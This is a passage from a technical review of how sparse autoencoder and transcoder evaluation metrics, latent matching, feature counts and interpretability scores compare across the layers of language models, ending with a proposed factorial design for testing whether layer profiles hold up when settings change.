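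Equal relative errors at different layers would affect the output by different amounts even if later layers didn't respond to them. Suppose the stream grows eightfold between an early layer and the output. A 10% error at the early layer would be only 1.25% of the final stream, while a 10% error at the last layer would still be 10%. This alone would make early dictionaries score better on the loss measure.

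When Delisle and Tan inserted an SAE into Pythia 1.4B, the loss was 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. The unmodified model's loss is the same in all three comparisons, so the SAE at layer 23 raised the loss by 0.44 more than the one at layer 12. These results don't show whether the layer 23 SAE is a worse dictionary or whether its errors matter more because no later layer can dilute or correct them.

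### How later layers respond to errors

Experiments suggest that later layers react to a vector added to the residual stream, but not in the same way in every model. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected such a vector and measured how much of it remained at each later layer. The component along the injected direction decayed exponentially. The later layers must have partly cancelled the vector, because growth of the stream alone would reduce the vector's share of the stream but not its length.

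*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) tracked disturbances caused by typos and similar input errors through the layers of five models. In some models, the disturbance peaked early and mostly disappeared by the middle layers. In others, it grew towards the output, and within a model family it grew more in larger models. An SAE's error may behave differently, but these results make it unlikely that one correction for depth would suit every model.

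The direction of an error can matter more than how many dimensions it affects. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) intervened about an eighth of the way through several models. Randomising about four dimensions closely tied to the prediction changed the output distribution by 0.052 nats, slightly more than the 0.047 nats from halving thousands of other dimensions. Later layers partly corrected the disturbances to the small subspaces.

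The computation that follows an error also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on what later layers computed, while skipping an early layer had a larger effect. An early error can therefore disrupt many later computations, whereas a late error mostly alters the prediction directly. This counteracts the dilution of early errors, and the loss alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

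Within a single layer, the size of an error is a better guide to how much it harms the model's performance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided SAE errors at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into two parts, and each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) compared layers using simple approximations of what each one does. The relative error of these approximations and the change in output often had a rank correlation above 0.7 in the larger models, but the correlation was often weaker in the intermediate layers.

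### Choosing a baseline for the loss

Many papers report the loss recovered instead of the raw rise. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss with the activation set to zero, replaced by its reconstruction, or left alone. The denominator depends on the layer, just as the variance does in FVU.

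Suppose a transcoder raises the loss by 0.05 at each of two layers. If setting the MLP output to zero raises the loss by 8 at one layer and 0.1 at the other, the transcoders recover 99.4% and 50% of the loss. Differences this large are realistic. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan removed only the component along a later layer's PC1 from one MLP's output at a time. This raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 at layer 1 and had no measurable effect at layer 10. A transcoder at layer 1 could therefore get most of its score by reconstructing the massive activations, which is the same problem that variance explained has.

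The percentage is still useful for measuring how much of a block's contribution a transcoder preserves, and the raw rise for measuring how much harm the transcoder does in use. A comparison of layers should include both.

Another possible baseline is a random error of the same length at the same layer, which would adjust for the layer's sensitivity. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, SAE errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random ones did, depending on the layer. A commenter on *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* objected that activations don't vary equally in all directions, so a random error falls mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions. This objection is especially serious for comparing layers, because the imbalance between directions changes with depth. Random errors drawn to match each layer's pattern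 of variance would be a fairer baseline.

A small rise in loss doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction either. *Prisma* (2025) found that inserting the reconstructions from some SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, lowered the loss, with greater improvement in later layers. The SAEs may have removed noise, but they also changed what the model computes. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) measures the squared error at every layer after the insertion, as well as the loss. This shows whether later activations return to near their original values or produce a similar prediction with different values. Comparing SAEs at several depths would also require scaling each of those errors to the layer where it occurs.

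### Other benchmarks for dictionaries

Researchers could test whether the latents are useful instead of measuring reconstruction or loss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six such tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. The two that measure how selectively a researcher can remove a concept by deleting latents were unreliable. Scores on both could fall as training continued, and one test ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

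When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures separated the designs confidently, and four of those were reconstruction measures. This supports using squared error to choose between SAEs on the same layer, where the activations they reconstruct have the same variance and PC1. The SAEs were all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so the result doesn't justify using squared error to compare layers.

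The most reliable alternative trains probes on a few latents across 113 classification tasks. At one layer, differences as small as 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points exceeded the noise from repeating the test on the same SAE. But on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with random weights still scored 74.5%, compared with 88.1% for a trained SAE with the same L0. The random SAE's score reflects only information that is already easy to read from the activations, so it probably changes with depth, as ordinary probe accuracy does. Someone using this benchmark to compare layers would need a random SAE at every layer to find out how much of the differences between layers comes from the dictionaries.

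The probes also don't test the decoder, because they use only the latents' values. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions so that each latent wrote the wrong one, the score stayed at 88.1%. This benchmark therefore can't replace a reconstruction score, even if the random SAEs score the same at every layer.

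## Whether published layer profiles survive a change of settings

Changing the settings can move every layer's score and still leave the layers in the same order. A layer profile is robust if that order holds across different seeds, widths, sparsity levels, token counts and normalisations. Layers with nearly equal scores will sometimes swap places by chance, so it makes more sense to test pairs of layers than the whole order. If $S_s(a)$ is the score of layer $a$ under settings $s$, the claim that layer $a$ scores higher than layer $b$ is robust if

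$$S_s(a) - S_s(b) > 0$$

for every reasonable choice of $s$, by more than two seeds typically differ.

Few researchers have run this test in full, and pooling separate studies is a poor substitute because they measure different things. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* notes that some studies compare layers by what a probe can decode, some by the similarity of two layers' activations, and some by a geometric quantity such as curvature. But researchers have partly tested three common claims: that latents persist or vanish between layers, that some layers hold more latents or more interpretable ones, and that the middle layers are best for downstream tasks.

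### Matching latents between layers

To find out whether a latent persists, researchers usually train one SAE per layer and look for similar decoder directions. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match, which pairs each latent at layer A with exactly one at layer B. If $d_i^A$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer A, the method looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

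$$\sum_i \|d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2 = \sum_i \|d_i^A\|^2 + \sum_i \|d_i^B\|^2 - 2\sum_i d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B.$$

The first two sums on the right are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing has the largest total dot product. The method needs only the SAEs' weights and no text.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs, in which each latent is active only above its own learned threshold. The original decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so those lengths don't reflect the scale of the activations. Before matching, they therefore multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's threshold, divided the latent's encoder weights by the same number and set the threshold to 1. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. If the decoder vectors started at length 1, each one's new length is the size of the smallest contribution its latent makes when active.

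For decoder vectors, the method then maximises

$$\sum_i \theta_i^A\, \theta_{\pi(i)}^B \cos\left(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\right).$$

If every activation at layer B became $c$ times as long, all its thresholds would grow by the same factor, and the best pairing would stay the same. So the rescaling affects the pairing only through differences between latents within a layer. The squared error of a pair does depend on scale, however. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared error of 0.2 if both thresholds are 1, and 20 if both are 10. A single cut-off for a good match would therefore be stricter at layers with larger activations.

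Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model to compare the written descriptions of matched latents in Gemma 2 2B. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed noticeably similar to their matches for about five layers. Taken at face value, these results mean early latents vanish quickly and later ones persist.

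The researchers suspected that unequal sparsity explained the poor matches in early layers. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 had L0 values of 141, 59 and 125. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better. But matches with the same meaning were still rare between layers 5 and 10, where L0 was steady at 68 to 77, so unequal sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

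### How often latents match within one layer

A low match rate between layers is hard to interpret without knowing how often two SAEs trained on the same layer match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP block in Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

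Suppose researchers measured the following match rates, always comparing SAEs with different seeds. The numbers are invented.

| | Layers 5 and 6 | Layers 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate within each layer | 30% | 80% |
| Match rate between the two layers | 27% | 56% |
| Between divided by within | 90% | 70% |

The raw rate at which latents persist is about twice as high for the later pair of layers as for the earlier pair. But even two identical layers would match only about as often as two runs on a single layer do. Dividing the match rate between layers by the rate within a layer roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the earlier layers are almost as alike as two runs on a single layer, and the later pair differs more. The correction is only rough because latents that recur across seeds may persist across layers more or less often than the others.

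The baseline in real models also varies with depth. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the earliest layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents generally became more reproducible with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though not in every Pythia setting. Two runs on the same layer therefore tend to agree least in the early layers, where SAE Match also found few good matches. In GPT-2, most latents with a match at the next layer also recurred across seeds. A latent that seems to disappear at the next layer might also have been missing from an SAE retrained on its own layer.

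The baseline also depends on the SAE's settings, so researchers can't borrow one from another paper unless its settings are similar. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with wider dictionaries and with more active latents, and more overlap with longer training. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the share of latents that recurred in at least 95% of runs fell from 62% to 50%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of latents matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, but only 55% did in SAEs with 32,768 latents and twice the $k$. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93% match rate for an SAE with just 15 latents.

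Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. But when Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by their position in the dictionary, without any matching, the error was high, so most latents had not simply stayed where they started. The shared seed could still have made the dictionaries more alike than independent runs would be. All layers shared the seed, so it would explain the rise in matches with depth only if its influence also grew with depth.

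The choice of baseline can change how strong a result looks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses an SAE's comparison with itself, which scores 1, as the baseline. It found an average similarity of only 0.376 between SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. A similarity of 0.3 between two layers would look much stronger against 0.376 than against 1.

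### What counts as the same latent

Two latents with closely matching decoder directions can still do different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder directions and activation patterns can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can point in the same direction but activate on different tokens, for example when one SAE splits a feature by context, or they can activate on exactly the same tokens while pointing at right angles.

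Their proof concerns two SAEs at the same location. Feature directions can drift between layers, so a decoder comparison there could also miss a latent that still activates on the same tokens. Researchers could measure both decoder similarity and activation similarity, with a separate seed baseline for each.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in another SAE. At layer 6 of DINOv2, an image transformer, 208 of 512 strong decoder matches failed this test. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so the matches were informative, but a profile that counted every strong match as the same latent would overstate how many have the same effect.

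### Counting features by layer

Another kind of claim concerns how many features a layer represents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate this from how evenly an SAE's latents share the total activation. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share over many tokens, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If 100 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 100. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

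In Pythia-70M, the count peaked in an early MLP layer, fell through the middle layers and rose again before a final decline. The researchers point out that intrinsic dimension, which doesn't depend on overall scale, also peaks partway through a network, which gives the profile some independent support. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the model's weights, and it worked well across most dictionary sizes and sparsity coefficients.

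The absolute counts are less reliable. The paper gives both 5,600 and about 10,000 effective features for the peak layer. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that SAE settings affect the count, but argue that comparisons under identical settings remain valid because changing the settings shifts all measurements systematically. Such a shift preserves the order of the layers only if it is similar at each layer.

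One of their own experiments shows how a layer profile might not survive a change of settings. In a small network trained on a parity task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1, but kept rising when it was 0.01. If the loss uses plain squared error, making the activations ten times as long has the same effect as cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01. The same coefficient could therefore give a count that levels off at one layer but keeps rising at another where activations are longer. Widening both dictionaries might then change which layer has the higher count.

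Massive activations could also distort the count. Suppose 100 latents share the activation equally on ordinary tokens, and one more latent is active only on the first token of each 128-token passage. If its value there is 127 times the total at an ordinary token, it accounts for half of all activation, and the count falls from 100 to 20 even though the ordinary tokens haven't changed. This could partly explain a drop in the middle layers, where massive activations are common. For Pythia-70M, the researchers used one group of released SAEs and checked that the count settled after about 20,000 samples, which addresses sampling noise but not the effect of the SAEs' settings.

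### Interpretability scores from untrained models

An untrained model can show how much of a profile would appear without any learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. The researchers then tested how well a language model could use each description to tell which marked tokens had really activated the latent.

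Scores for the trained and random models were often similar. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the scores fell with depth whether or not the model was trained. Since a similar decline can occur without learning, the decline in the trained models is not enough to show that they learn more complicated features in later layers. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their SAEs' advantage in interpretability shrank with depth, and a random model would have been a useful control there.

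Another profile did depend on training. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained models. It was usually lower in random models, where latents did not become more complex in later layers. The claim that later latents depend less on single words therefore has better support than the claim that they are harder to describe.

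The team also repeated parts of the experiment with different settings, and most results held. The curves were similar when the team trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. For Pythia 160M, the curves were also stable for dictionaries of 16 to 128 latents per activation dimension and for $k$ of 16 or 32.

Too little training did change one profile. In Pythia 1B, interpretability showed no overall decline with depth when the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, but it fell sharply with depth when they were trained on only one million. Undertrained SAEs can therefore produce a decline that disappears with more data. The increase in token spread appeared at both training lengths.

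A random model is a good control for patterns that come from the text or the architecture, but a poor one for artefacts of training. Delisle and Tan found that random copies of Pythia 160M had no dominant first principal component at any layer. If that component distorts a trained model's profile, the random profile won't contain the distortion, so subtracting it from the trained profile won't remove the distortion.

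The results also depend on how the random weights are chosen. Most of the random copies that Heap's team made kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. These copies behaved more like the trained model than a model with the original starting weights did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations. The researchers suggest that the scale of the weights at each layer affects how activations grow. A control that keeps this scale is better for comparing layers.

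Seed baselines can also help here, because reproducibility distinguishes trained models from random ones where interpretability scores may not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of reproducible latents fell sharply, although descriptions of individual latents could still score well.

### Whether the middle layers are best

The evidence that middle layers are best for downstream tasks depends less on trained tools. Skean and colleagues used 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. Classification requires a trained probe, but in the standard benchmark, clustering groups embeddings by distance and reranking sorts texts by cosine similarity, without fitting a classifier to labels. Some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, so the result can't come only from how the researchers trained the probes.

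That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 24 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last layer would come first in only about one task out of 24. The average lead over tasks is stronger evidence. Suppose each layer's score on each task has independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. By chance alone, the earlier layer with the best average over 32 tasks would then lead the final layer by about 1 point. The reported leads were 2% to 16%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, especially for the larger ones.

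Massive activations would probably reduce any peak in the middle layers. If an embedding is the average over all token positions, a massive activation at the first token adds nearly the same vector to every text's embedding, divided by the number of tokens. Texts of similar length would then look more alike, whatever they were about. This should hurt the middle layers more than the final layer, where the massive activations have usually disappeared.

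Skean and colleagues also report measures that need no trained tool or labels. One is the entropy of the activations' eigenvalues, which dips in Pythia's middle layers. They interpret this dip as compression. But a massive activation caused most of a similar dip in Llama 3 8B, so the dip is weak evidence about how the model represents the rest of the text.

Curvature is a better check. It is the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next:

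$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right), \qquad v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $L$ is the number of tokens. A massive first token affects only $v_1$, and so only one of the $L-2$ angles. As Pythia 410M trained, its curvature fell most noticeably in the middle layers, which suggests that something does change there apart from the massive token.

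Curvature also correlated strongly with task performance in that model. But neighbouring layers are so similar that two unrelated measures can correlate merely because both change smoothly with depth. The correlation would be stronger evidence of a link if it held across models at a fixed relative depth.

An earlier study from the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found that intermediate layers beat the final layer by at least 2% on average in all three architectures it tested. It also used 32 tasks from the same benchmark, so it is not an independent test of the method. Skean's five image models provide a more useful comparison. Only one peaked in the middle, and it was also the only one trained to predict the next piece of its input, as language models are. This suggests that the training objective matters, though the models also differed in other ways.

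The claim that some intermediate layer usually beats the last one therefore seems fairly robust, but the exact location of the best layer is not. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites work in which shallow layers were enough for simple tasks while complex abstractions required deeper ones. So a benchmark with a different mix of tasks could change which layer has the best average score, even if each task's curve stayed the same.

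### A design for testing several settings together

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* is a useful model for a fuller test. In wider SAEs, latents for rare features switched off more often when someone paraphrased the text, but those SAEs also had a larger $k$. The researchers traced the problem to $k$ by training SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, with three seeds each (27 SAEs).

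They also compared their smallest and largest configurations at three token counts. The share of rare latents that stayed active fell considerably with more training, but it was lower in the largest configuration each time, at 0.793 against 0.802 after 200,000 tokens and 0.585 against 0.650 after 10 million.

Their comparison of layers was less thorough. They measured how well a latent's distance from the activation cut-off predicted whether it would switch off, using one width and one $k$ at seven layers of GPT-2. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.850 at layer 4 to 0.747 at layer 11. Layer 8 was the exception, at 0.728, which was lower than any later layer. Its score came from one seed and the others were averages of two, so we can't tell whether the layer or the run was unusual.

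A study of layer profiles could add the layer as another factor. The score for layer $l$ under settings $s$ would then be

$$S_s(l) = \mu + \alpha_l + \beta_s + \gamma_{l,s} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_l$ is the layer's effect, $\beta_s$ is the settings' effect, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between seeds. The term $\beta_s$ moves every layer by the same amount, so it can't change their order. Only $\gamma_{l,s}$, the extent to which the settings affect some layers more than others, can do that. For example, if raising $k$ moves two layers from 80% and 70% to 90% and 80%, only the numbers have changed. If it moves them to 90% and 95%, the conclusion has changed too.

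With four layers, three widths, three values of $k$ and three seeds, this design takes 108 training runs, and testing a second normalisation doubles that. A smaller study could start from one standard recipe and change the width, $k$ and normalisation one at a time. With four layers and two seeds, that takes 32 runs. It would miss effects that appear only when two settings are combined, such as a large $k$ that causes problems only in a narrow dictionary. Researchers could then run the full design for the pairs of layers whose order changed or whose scores were close.
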